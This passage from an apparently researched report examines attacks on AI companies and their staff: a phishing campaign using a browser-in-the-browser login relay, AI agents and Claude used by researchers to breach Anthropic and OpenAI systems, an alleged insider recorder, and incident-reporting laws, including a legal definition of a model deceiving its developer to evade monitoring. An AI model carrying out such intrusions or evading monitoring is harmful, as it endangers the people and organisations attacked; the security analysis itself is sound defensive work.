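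A company in that position might well want an outside expert's opinion, and an analyst who studied the subject would have good reason to give one. As far as is known, the email offered no money or job, only the chance to influence an important company. Because the dispute was sensitive, the request may also have seemed confidential, which would discourage the analyst from asking colleagues whether it was real.

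The rest of the email is not public, and neither is the analyst's response.

### From the invitation to the false login page

The opening emails in July contained no malicious links, so a mail filter that looks for dangerous links and attachments would have found nothing to block. They invited the recipient to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to contribute to a report by the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations on AI export controls and supply chains. Policy experts often receive genuine invitations of this kind.

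The attackers then waited for a reply before sending the malicious link. A reply showed that the address was in use and the recipient was interested, and it meant the link would arrive in an existing conversation rather than in a stranger's first message. Waiting also limited how many people saw the link, which left defenders fewer copies to find.

Anyone who replied received a shortened link, which hid its destination and supposedly led to more information. The link went first to a website the attackers controlled, which showed what looked like the loading screen of OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. Behind that screen, the site checked whether the visitor was a person or a program, probably to keep out the programs that security companies use to inspect links.

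The visitor then arrived at a second website that appeared to show a shared OneDrive folder. Clicking a document or the sign-in prompt opened what looked like a new Chrome window with a Microsoft login form, but the window was part of the web page. Woollacott (2026), in *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*, identifies the technique as "browser-in-the-browser". The attackers had adapted Frameless BitB, a free tool for this technique.

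This trick undermines the common advice to check the web address before typing a password, because a false window can display any address, including Microsoft's real one. Only the actual browser's address bar, further up the screen, shows where the visitor is. A suspicious visitor could also try to drag the login window past the edge of the page, which is impossible if the window is just a picture.

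Older versions of the trick loaded the login form in a frame, a web page embedded inside another. Capstone Technologies Group's *TA419 Impersonates US Officials Using Frameless BitB for AI Espionage* explains that Microsoft and other companies configure their login pages not to load in frames. The newer tool draws the form directly on the page, so this protection no longer applies.

A relay of the kind described in the first section passed whatever the victim typed to Microsoft's real servers. TA419 had added its own script, which showed the attackers the victim's progress and a live view of the session. The script also submitted one-time codes as soon as they were valid and accepted Microsoft's offer to keep the user signed in, which makes a stolen session last longer. The attackers could then copy the session cookies (small files that hold the session token) and open the victim's account.

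Markovic and Mascellino both write that such a login also passes conditional access checks, which are an organisation's rules for limiting logins by, for example, place or device. That is probably too broad, because a rule that admits only computers the organisation manages should usually stop the attack, since the login reaches Microsoft from the attackers' server.

Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, writes that some of the later messages carried files with malware, and InternetUA's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic* (2026) also mentions an infected document. The more detailed accounts by Markovic, Mascellino and Woollacott describe only the false login page. TA419 may have used both methods, but it seems likelier that someone mistook the documents in the false OneDrive folder for malware, since both articles relied on other news reports and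 Stan also gets Crebo-Rediker's first name wrong.

### How Alex Engler caught it

One of the July emails reached Alex Engler, a former White House official who heads the Penn Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy. It appeared to come from Parker and invited him "to join a new AI policy project". Engler told Reuters that the email "felt slightly, nebulously off" (*Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*). He checked with others in the field and realised he was dealing with an impostor.

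Engler did not name a mistake in the email, and there may not have been an obvious one. The invitation was plausible, Parker is a real person with the right background, and the first message had no link to inspect. If Engler had replied and later followed the link, he would have seen a convincing OneDrive folder and gone through a login that worked.

Asking other people was a way to check whether Parker was really setting up a project, which was harder for the attackers to fake. They controlled only one email conversation, so to survive a check by phone or through a mutual acquaintance, they would have had to deceive those people too or take over their accounts. The quality of the false login page also didn't matter, because Engler never had to judge it.

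The check works only if the recipient chooses whom to ask. Jason Saayman, the axios maintainer, had also seen what looked like confirmation from other people, but the attackers had invited him to a Slack workspace they had filled with fake profiles. Replying to a suspicious email to ask whether it is genuine, or calling a number in it, has the same weakness.

Parker told Reuters that Engler was one of two people she knew of who had received suspicious messages in her name in early July. Another weakness of impersonating a well-known person in a small field is that the recipients know one another, and some of them know the person. If TA419 wrote to nine people and each had an assumed one-in-five chance of checking with someone, the chance that at least one would check is about 87% (1 − 0.8⁹). The risk of discovery grows quickly with each extra target, which may be one reason the group wrote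 to so few people and changed names during July.

One person's discovery of the impersonation protects other targets only if they hear about it. Engler's questions presumably alerted some of his colleagues, but Proofpoint warned people publicly twelve weeks after the first July email.

According to Mascellino, Proofpoint advised potential targets to treat unexpected approaches about their subject as a possible first stage of an attack, and to verify them through "another independent medium". Engler had done much the same on instinct. In December 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center had similarly advised people not to assume that a message purportedly from a current or former senior US official was authentic, and noted that some impostors asked about US policy (IC3, 2025).

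This advice has a drawback for people in policy work, who depend on hearing from strangers. An expert who makes calls to check every invitation before answering will answer fewer of them. The check is easier to justify just before opening a shared document or logging in than before every polite reply, though by then the attackers know the expert is interested.

Engler's case is also a biased sample, since Reuters could interview him because he had noticed the deception. People who typed a password into the fake window might still not know they were deceived, and any who did find out would have less reason to talk to a reporter.

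### How far the emails got

On the five-stage scale, the email to Engler counts as delivered, and there is no sign that he did what the attackers wanted. The outcomes for the other targets, including the analyst approached in February, are not public.

At least one target may have replied to the message, which is enough to count as acting on it under the scale. TA419 sent the link only to people who replied, yet Proofpoint described the link and the false login page in detail. Proofpoint's researchers may instead have reached the page another way, for example by replying with a target's permission or by finding the website through the group's other infrastructure.

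InternetUA reports that specialists had found no confirmation of a successful break-in or data leak, and that the activity could be more extensive than is known. It took this from another Ukrainian outlet, which cited Proofpoint, so the wording may have changed. Proofpoint would also struggle to detect a break-in at an organisation that does not use its products. Nothing published shows that TA419 took over anyone's account, although the title of Proofpoint's report says that the group "Impersonates its Way into US AI Policy Circles".

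None of the stages applies to Anthropic. The attackers needed nothing from its systems, since they could have found a senior employee's name and job title in public sources.

### Policy plans or technology

The targets included experts on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. Proofpoint concluded that this choice of targets suggested "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". Such experts rarely have access to model weights or code, but their email may include draft proposals, comments from officials and frank opinions about which measures are likely to pass.

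A foreign government could use such information before any decision became public. For example, if it learned that Washington planned to restrict a type of chip, its companies could buy more of them before the restriction began. Mascellino reports that Proofpoint placed the campaigns in the context of US–China rivalry over export controls and distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. In both disputes, American policy affects what technology Chinese companies can get, so it is hard to separate an interest in policy from an interest in technology.

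The group's history supports Proofpoint's interpretation. TA419 had previously focused on defence, national security, energy and foreign policy, and Proofpoint sees AI policy as an extension of that work. A group that wanted algorithms would be more likely to email the engineers who develop them, as the senders of the 2024 malware emails to OpenAI staff apparently did.

The content of the lures is weaker evidence of motive, because an invitation to an AI policy committee suits an AI policy expert whatever the attacker wants from the account. The earlier targets also included defence contractors, which hold technical secrets. Proofpoint sees only part of the group's email, so it could have missed messages to AI company staff. Its phrase "rather than technology theft alone" allows for both motives.

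Parker thought an interest in policy plans would be unsurprising given the competition between the two countries, but added "if that indeed was what the objective was". Engler told Reuters that he could not speculate about why someone would try to hack him.

Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025) describes a similar campaign in 2025, in which emails impersonated John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China. The emails went to people involved in trade policy towards China at government agencies, business groups, law firms and think tanks, and to at least one foreign government. Proofpoint attributed that campaign to a different group, TA415, which SecurityWeek describes as a private government contractor in the Chinese city of Chengdu. If both attributions are right, two separate groups posed as well-known policy figures within about a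 year, so the interest in American policy probably did not originate with one team.

A policy expert's stolen account could also help an attacker reach an AI company. Policy experts correspond with staff at these companies, and an email from an expert's real account would pass many of the checks that an impostor's would fail. No one has reported that TA419 tried this.

### How strong the link to China is

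Proofpoint based its attribution partly on malware and internet infrastructure, and the published details of the 2026 emails add little evidence of either kind. The phishing tool is free to download. TA419 usually registers its web addresses through NameSilo and hides its servers behind Cloudflare, and both companies have many ordinary customers. If malware connects the group to China, that malware presumably comes from other operations.

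The targets are stronger evidence of Chinese involvement. Markovic reports that the group had also registered web addresses resembling those of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, and the Japan–Taiwan Exchange Association, which handles Japan's unofficial relations with Taiwan. Few governments would be as interested as China's in American export controls, Japanese defence and Taiwan at once. This makes China's involvement likely, though it doesn't show who gave the orders. Proofpoint calls the group "China-aligned", while InternetUA goes further and says the Chinese government supports it.

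Proofpoint has a commercial interest in this case because it sells email filtering, detection of lookalike web addresses, staff training and protection against account takeovers. But its main recommendations were to use passkeys and to verify approaches independently, and an organisation can do both without becoming a customer.

Part of its account also has outside support, since Engler and Parker confirmed to Reuters that someone had sent emails in her name in early July. The February email is publicly known only through Proofpoint, as is the technical evidence that the same group was behind the July emails.

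The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters, and China has long denied carrying out cyberespionage. When Anthropic in November 2025 accused Chinese state-sponsored hackers of misusing Claude, China's foreign ministry replied that the company had no evidence and that China opposes hacking, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. China would deny an accusation whether or not it was true, so its denials are little evidence either way.

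### A person's name and a brand name

Scams that use an AI company's brand probably reach far more people than scams that use an employee's identity. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (June 2026) reports a growing number of campaigns that imitate ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek and Claude.

Phishing that uses a company's brand can work on anyone who uses the product or wants to, so the sender can write one message for a very large audience and still profit if almost everyone ignores it. TA419 instead had to impersonate someone whose request would matter to one particular analyst, and choose a subject that few people work on. That takes research, and the resulting message is of little use against anyone else.

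Defences against mass phishing also work less well against a targeted email. A mail provider can block a false Claude offer after seeing it in thousands of inboxes, but it has nothing to compare with a single email about military policy written for one reader. The AI company can also do less to help. It can have a copy of its website taken down and set up its email so that other mail systems reject messages that forge its addresses, but neither measure stops someone from opening an account elsewhere under an employee's name. The address used by the false Anthropic employee is not public.

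Most scams using Claude's name probably reflect the product's popularity, so their number is a poor measure of how many spies are interested in Anthropic. The February email is better evidence of interest in the company, since its sender had followed Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon closely enough to write a believable request about it. But the attackers were after an analyst's account and may have picked Anthropic only because it was in the news.

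Anthropic appears to have made no public comment on the impersonation. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) came out shortly before Proofpoint's findings, but it covers misuse of Claude, and an attacker can impersonate an employee without using Claude. It is also unknown whether Proofpoint told Anthropic or the employee before publishing. An early warning would have let the employee alert the outside experts most likely to receive another such email.

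## Other ways into AI companies: the 2026 cases at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026, two teams of security researchers got into systems at Anthropic and OpenAI through software flaws. Federal prosecutors also charged an OpenAI engineer that year with using a hidden device to record conversations in an executive conference room. None of these cases is known to have started with a phishing message, so they are useful for judging how much of an AI company's exposure depends on someone fooling its staff.

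### Cathedral's AI agents at Anthropic

Cathedral got in while working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding and reporting security flaws within set rules. Former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, founded the start-up. It used AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to search for weak points.

The agents found a way in within 12 hours, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which relays the Washington Post's account of a draft of Cathedral's report. They exploited flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and several other companies use for administration and sales. Anthropic's spokesperson said Cathedral had first spent several days trying unsuccessfully to break into Anthropic's own software. The whole effort therefore seems to have taken longer than the headlines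 suggest.

Cathedral reached parts of Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems, as Chowdhary reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026). The researchers had access to meeting notes, salary and job offer details, and Slack conversations about advanced models. According to Anthropic, they did not reach customers' messages to its models, the models' answers, its AI systems' code or the model weights.

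An attacker who phished someone in HR or sales might have seen similar material. Like the Mixpanel data, it could also make later phishing more convincing. For example, an email about a new employee's contract could include the correct salary.

Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. That is better than learning of an intrusion from a tip, as OpenAI did with the SweetSpecter emails. But the monitoring may have missed other steps, and a hostile intruder could have copied a lot in a few hours. Anthropic switched off the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix, and told federal officials. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

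### The dispute over Cathedral's findings

Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about what the test showed. In its draft, Cathedral described a serious gap between what attackers can now do and how well the United States protects its most sensitive technology. It called the result a wake-up call for American companies, because weaknesses in ordinary business software were enough to endanger a very advanced company.

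If Anthropic's list of what Cathedral did not reach is accurate, Anthropic's complaint that Cathedral overstated the national security significance is justified on the most important point. Salaries and sales contacts are of little use to a foreign AI programme. The Slack conversations are harder to dismiss because they may have touched on research techniques, but neither company has published their contents.

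Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Washington Post's request and concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem. He thought that outside applications that connect to a company's systems are a risk almost everywhere, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Stamos works for neither party to the dispute, so his is the most useful judgement available on how serious the findings were.

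Anthropic also accused Cathedral of not fully following the programme's rules and of not truthfully disclosing everything it did inside Anthropic's systems. Cathedral said in its defence that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with good practice in security research. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the logs. To make the second accusation, Anthropic presumably had records of activity that Cathedral left out, which would suggest its logging was fairly thorough.

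### Hacktron and the accounts of OpenAI staff

Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude. Its researchers wrote that on 25 July they "chained two critical vulnerabilities" to take over several employees' ChatGPT accounts, as quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). The break-in became widely known in mid-September.

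*Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026) describes two flaws, one in a web forum and the other in OpenAI's single sign-on. Single sign-on lets a person use one login for several services, so a weakness in a minor website can sometimes give an attacker access to a more important one.

It is uncertain whether the attack required an employee to do anything, such as open a page or approve a login. Some attacks on sign-on systems need a logged-in person to follow a prepared link, while others need nothing from the victim. If Hacktron's attack needed such a link, it involved a small element of phishing. Even a careful employee would have had little to notice, because a link to a familiar forum looks harmless and nobody has to type a password into a false page.

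The researchers could read a private code repository through these ChatGPT accounts. Many people now connect their AI assistant to their work files so that it can search documents or edit code. Anyone who takes over the assistant's account may get the same access. Employees who guard their email passwords may not consider their chatbot accounts equally sensitive.

The attack also took little effort. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* puts the number of researchers at three, and the work took less than 72 hours, or at most nine person-days. RAND's weakest class of attacker is one person with a few days. Hacktron's team was larger and made up of professionals, but the difference in effort is small enough that an attacker might reasonably try software flaws before phishing anyone.

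*Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) presents the case as a sign of how quickly AI is making sophisticated hacking easier. AI probably is making it easier, but this case alone can't show by how much, because nobody ran the same attack without Claude. The Cathedral result adds some support for Bradbury's view, since the agents there also found a working route in hours.

### The recorder behind the television

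The third case involves an insider. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced the arrest on 9 October of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He is presumed innocent, and the details below are prosecutors' allegations unless stated otherwise.

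On or about 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. OpenAI determined that the recorder had been there since about 28 September. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he was not authorized to enter it or attend meetings there.

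On 5 October, Alfozan entered the room and appeared to look behind the television, according to the prosecutors' press release, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026). The same day, OpenAI's security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, his identity card and a second, similar recorder.

Some later reports misdate the planting of the device. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* describes the 5 October camera footage as showing Alfozan planting it, but OpenAI had found the device five days earlier. A photo caption in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) instead describes an attempt to retrieve it, which fits the Justice Department's dates.

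### The searches and the chatbot prompts

Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* that before 28 September, Alfozan had asked a "productivity tool" about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms, calendars and "leadership and exec" locations. An employee could have innocent reasons for asking any one of these questions. An outsider would have had to phish someone or watch the building to learn the same facts.

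The alleged chatbot prompts are more incriminating. Between 24 and 30 September, someone using an account linked to Alfozan's wife asked about building a "continuous audio recorder", improving "live listening" and encrypting a memory card. On 27 and 28 September, the user asked about a particular device and gave its MAC address, an identifier specific to one piece of hardware. If that address matches the recorder behind the television, it links the account to the device much more firmly than general questions about recorders do. The FBI believes Alfozan typed the prompts, but prosecutors would still have to show that. The Justice Department's announcement did not say that his wife had been charged.

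Prosecutors later described a much larger set of recordings. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, at least one involving representatives of a foreign government. Many of the discussions may contain trade secrets. Investigators also found AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content. Prosecutors say Alfozan also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, as Moon reported in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

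A device in place for two days is unlikely to have produced all of these recordings. If prosecutors are right about them, some probably came from earlier occasions or another device, and OpenAI's staff missed those.

### The Saudi connection

After Alfozan's arrest, prosecutors asking a judge to keep him in custody alleged that he had Saudi backing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing* (2026). They say he used WhatsApp to discuss the kingdom's AI initiatives with a member of the Saudi royal family, and was also in touch with officials at the communications ministry. In May 2026, the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan allegedly answered "100", slang for complete agreement.

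The message reads like an attempt to recruit Alfozan, but it doesn't show what for. Saudi Arabia is building an AI industry, so it has an obvious reason to want its engineers back. Asking someone to change jobs is legal and needs no deception, so it would not count as social engineering. The case would be different if the royal or an official had asked Alfozan to bring recordings, but none of the reported messages contains such a request.

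CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that prosecutors allege a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets that Alfozan's wife and infant son used to leave the country in October. The Saudi government also offered to pay part of his bail. Both are good evidence that he could get help to leave the United States, which is what the judge had to decide. They are weaker evidence that he was spying for Saudi Arabia, because governments sometimes help citizens who are in legal trouble abroad.

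Magistrate judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail, finding a "significant" risk that he would fail to appear in court (Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026)). On 24 November, Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* attributes the decision to insufficient evidence that he was spying on OpenAI for the Saudi government.

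Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence wrongly assumed their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The prosecutors asked the court on 25 November to revoke his release, and a hearing was due on 3 December.

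The evidence therefore varies considerably by claim. OpenAI says a recorder was in the room. Prosecutors have set out specific evidence that Alfozan was responsible for it, but no jury has tested that evidence. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government, and the judge who granted bail was unconvinced by the evidence that he spied for Saudi Arabia.

### What each intruder needed

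Setting the cases beside an ordinary phishing attack shows how little they depended on an employee's judgement about a message.

| Case | What the intruder needed | What the intruder reached | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing of an employee | A believable message and one person who acts on it | Whatever that person's account opens | The recipient, a filter, the company's monitoring or an outsider |
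| Cathedral at Anthropic | Flaws in outside business software | Parts of sales, HR and IT systems, and Slack messages | Anthropic's monitoring, for some of the activity |
| Hacktron at OpenAI | Two software flaws, possibly with some action by an employee | Several ChatGPT accounts and a private code repository | Uncertain whether OpenAI noticed before Hacktron told it |
| Alfozan at OpenAI (alleged) | A job at the company and a small recorder | Confidential conversations | OpenAI staff, for one device |

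Cathedral and Hacktron needed technical skill, which AI models now partly supply. A phisher needs less skill but depends on someone making a mistake, and a recipient may report the message. An insider needs neither a software flaw nor a victim, but getting hired or recruiting someone who already works there is difficult. The insider also takes a much greater personal risk than a phisher abroad, who may never face a court.

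An insider can also reach material that phishing would miss, because people say things in closed meetings that they would not put in writing. But a recorder picks up only what people say in one room, while a stolen account can contain years of messages.

### How much vigilance is worth

These cases are a poor guide to how often attackers get in by phishing, because they are included here for using other routes. The two tests also did not measure how easily staff would have fallen for a convincing phishing email. Bug bounty programmes commonly forbid participants from deceiving employees, so researchers look for software flaws even where a fake message might have worked faster.

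These cases show that attackers would still have other ways in even if employees never fell for phishing. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting in by phishing and, independently, a 20% chance of getting in through software. The chance that at least one works is 36% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). If employees never fell for phishing, it would drop by 16 percentage points, to 20%. If AI agents raised the chance of a software break-in to 60%, the total would be 68%, and stopping all phishing would lower it by only 8 points, to 60%.

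The figures are invented, but in general a company gains less from stopping phishing as the other routes become easier. The calculation could understate the value of vigilance, though. An employee who reports a strange message can alert the company to an attacker who is trying several routes at once. AI may also make phishing more effective, which would make careful staff more important.

Vigilance beyond checking email senders did help in the Alfozan case. Someone at OpenAI found the recorder within about two days, and security staff looked into an unattended bag. It is unclear whether the discovery was luck or part of a regular search for hidden devices, which would be more likely to find another recorder.

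Noticing a colleague's misconduct is also harder than noticing a stranger's. An engineer who walks down a corridor or asks which room is free looks like any other engineer. Treating such behaviour as suspicious would produce many false alarms and make the office unpleasant to work in. A lock that opens only for people with a reason to be in the room works without anyone having to be suspicious. Alfozan allegedly entered the conference room without authority, so OpenAI either had no such lock on the door or had one that didn't work.

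Limits on access would also have helped in the other two cases. Cathedral could read only what the outside software was connected to, and Hacktron only what the stolen ChatGPT accounts could open. The wide internal access that OpenAI's staff complained about lets any intruder reach more, whether the intruder has fooled an employee, found a flaw or works there.

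## What AI companies disclose about attacks on their staff

AI companies mostly decide whether to disclose attacks on their staff. California, New York and the European Union have written reporting rules for AI developers, but these mainly cover injuries, uncontrolled models and stolen weights. A company can therefore keep a failed phishing campaign secret indefinitely, and can usually do the same if the attackers obtained only research discussions.

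### Why OpenAI dominates the known cases

OpenAI itself disclosed four of the cases described above: the SweetSpecter emails, Mixpanel, axios and TanStack. In the last three, it needed its users to act, and a company can't easily ask for that without giving a reason. People whose details the Mixpanel thief had copied had to watch for phishing, and Mac users had to update OpenAI's apps after the axios and TanStack attacks.

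Users didn't have to do anything about the SweetSpecter emails, which OpenAI described five months later in a report on the misuse of its models. The report included the emails because the same group had used ChatGPT. If the group had only sent emails, OpenAI might not have published anything about it. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a later report in the series, has seven sections of case studies, all about people misusing OpenAI's models. It has no case about OpenAI's own staff, but they may still have been attacked that year, since the reports are meant to cover misuse of the models.

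Other OpenAI cases became public without the company's help. Anonymous sources told reporters about the forum breach, and the fraudsters who hijacked X accounts revealed the hijackings by posting from the accounts. The public learned about the Anthropic cases from fraudsters' posts, from Proofpoint and from a newspaper that had seen a draft of Cathedral's report.

Differences in disclosure could produce this pattern even if attackers treated every company alike. Suppose five AI companies each face ten attacks a year, and one discloses 30% of them while the other four each disclose 2%. Each year, the public would hear of three attacks on the first company and, on average, 0.8 on the other four combined (4 × 10 × 0.02). The first company would account for 79% of the known cases.

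OpenAI may also attract more attacks than its rivals, since ChatGPT made it the best-known company in the field. Testing that would require comparable figures from several companies. The cases above don't include Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral or the main Chinese developers, but this is poor evidence that nobody has tried to deceive their staff. Google is also so large that the press might describe an attack on one of its AI researchers as an attack on Google, without mentioning AI.

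### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report "critical safety incidents", which the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines as any of the following:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies model weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
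- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve a model doing certain things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

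The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Under the part about weights, if a phisher copied the weights of the world's most advanced model and nobody was hurt, the theft would not meet the definition. Stolen technical discussions and blocked phishing emails would not meet it either.

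The law might cover stolen discussions in one unlikely case. It counts losses of intangible property, so a theft might qualify if an AI model broke in without meaningful human oversight and caused a loss of more than $1 billion. But a lawyer could argue that copied information isn't lost. The duty also covers incidents "pertaining to" a developer's own models, so it might fall on the company whose model carried out the attack, not on the victim.

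New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines a critical safety incident the same way California does, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), but its reporting deadline is much shorter. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires a developer to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

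An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered more. In a copy on the legal website Counsel Stack, a "safety incident" included theft of model weights or unauthorized access to them, even if no one was hurt, as long as the incident provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act, which the governor signed in March 2026, dropped that wording and closely follows California's law, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

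California also requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, though they may redact details for security reasons. Outsiders can therefore read about a company's defences without learning how often attackers tested them. The law doesn't require developers to publish how they protect research discussions.

### The European code and the rule for listed companies

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to report to the EU's AI Office if their model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to a serious cybersecurity breach, or if they suspect with reasonable likelihood that it did. They have five days to report after learning of the model's involvement.

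The code counts the theft of weights as such a breach, whether or not anyone is hurt. Its definition also covers a model's "associated assets" taken from secure storage, which the glossary does not explain. A company might have to report stolen training code as an associated asset. Posts from a discussion forum fit the definition less well, because they are about models in general and a forum is not really secure storage. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open. A cautious company might therefore report the theft of forum posts anyway.

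The duty to report falls on the company whose model is involved, which may not be the company that was attacked. Hacktron's researchers used Claude to break into OpenAI. If that counted as a serious breach, the wording suggests that Anthropic should report it.

The code would not require a separate report on a blocked phishing attempt. It mentions near misses (situations in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't) only as information to include in a report on a serious incident that did happen.

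American securities law requires disclosure to protect investors. Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2023, a listed company that suffers a cybersecurity incident must decide without unreasonable delay whether it is material, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. If the incident is material, the company must file a public notice with the SEC within four business days of that decision. The US attorney general can delay the notice if publishing it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

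The rule matters to Anthropic because its shares began trading in November 2026. It had applied to list them on Nasdaq in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. Cathedral's break-in came before the listing.

Stolen research discussions could be material to a company like Anthropic, whose value depends heavily on being ahead of its rivals. The same theft is less likely to be material to Google's parent company, because AI research is only one part of a much larger business. Each company decides for itself whether a theft is material. OpenAI's executives kept quiet about the forum breach partly because the hacker had taken no customer data, and executives at a listed company who reasoned the same way might decide they had nothing to file.

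| Duty | Status | Deadline and recipient | Discussions stolen, but no weights or customer data | Phishing attempt blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days, Office of Emergency Services | No report, barring an extreme case | No report |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, Department of Financial Services | No report, barring an extreme case | No report |
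| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Five days, EU AI Office | Probably no report, unless a signatory's model was involved | No report |
| SEC rule | Applies to listed companies | Four business days after the company finds the incident material, public filing | Only if the company finds it material | No report |

### Reports the public will not see

Even when one of the AI laws requires a report, the public will probably not see it. California and New York exempt these reports from their public records laws, and the EU code also provides for confidential treatment. Only the SEC filing is public from the start.

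California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary from 2027, and New York's new office must do so from 2028. Both summaries will be anonymised and will combine information from several incidents. Anonymity may be hard to preserve because so few companies develop the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed that its rules would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. Describing one unusual theft might reveal the victim to anyone who follows the industry, so officials have a reason to leave out the details that would be most useful to others.

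Some of what the public knows about OpenAI's security came from its employees. According to Cooley, California's law bars retaliation against covered employees who disclose information about catastrophic risks, while New York's amended law dropped its protections for employees. An employee who complained about weak email filters would probably have to connect them to a catastrophic risk to be protected under California's law.

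### How to measure the response of staff

No AI company appears to publish the figures outsiders would need to judge how well its employees respond to phishing: how many people received, opened, clicked on and reported a message, and how soon the first report came in. OpenAI said that none of the SweetSpecter emails reached a corporate inbox, but its account includes no other figures of this kind.

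The sooner someone first reports a phishing message, the sooner the security team can delete it from other inboxes. Suppose 20 people at one company would click on a message, spread evenly over ten working hours, but the team removes it after one hour, when two have clicked. At another company only ten people would click over the same period, but the team takes eight hours to remove the message, and eight people click. The second company gets four times as many clicks even though its staff are more cautious.

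Fast reporting helps less against a small campaign like the SweetSpecter emails, in which Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets. The attacker may need only one click, and the company has few other copies of the email to delete. A report can still alert the company that someone is targeting it.

### A benchmark from a hospital

Some of these figures are available for UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses the fake phishing emails that the centre sent to its employees over eight months in 2023, covering 19,789 active full-time staff.

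The hospital randomly assigned employees to five groups of roughly 3,950. In four of them, anyone who clicked on the link saw a training page. The pages were either static or interactive, and gave either general advice or advice about the particular email. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw an error page that did not mention phishing.

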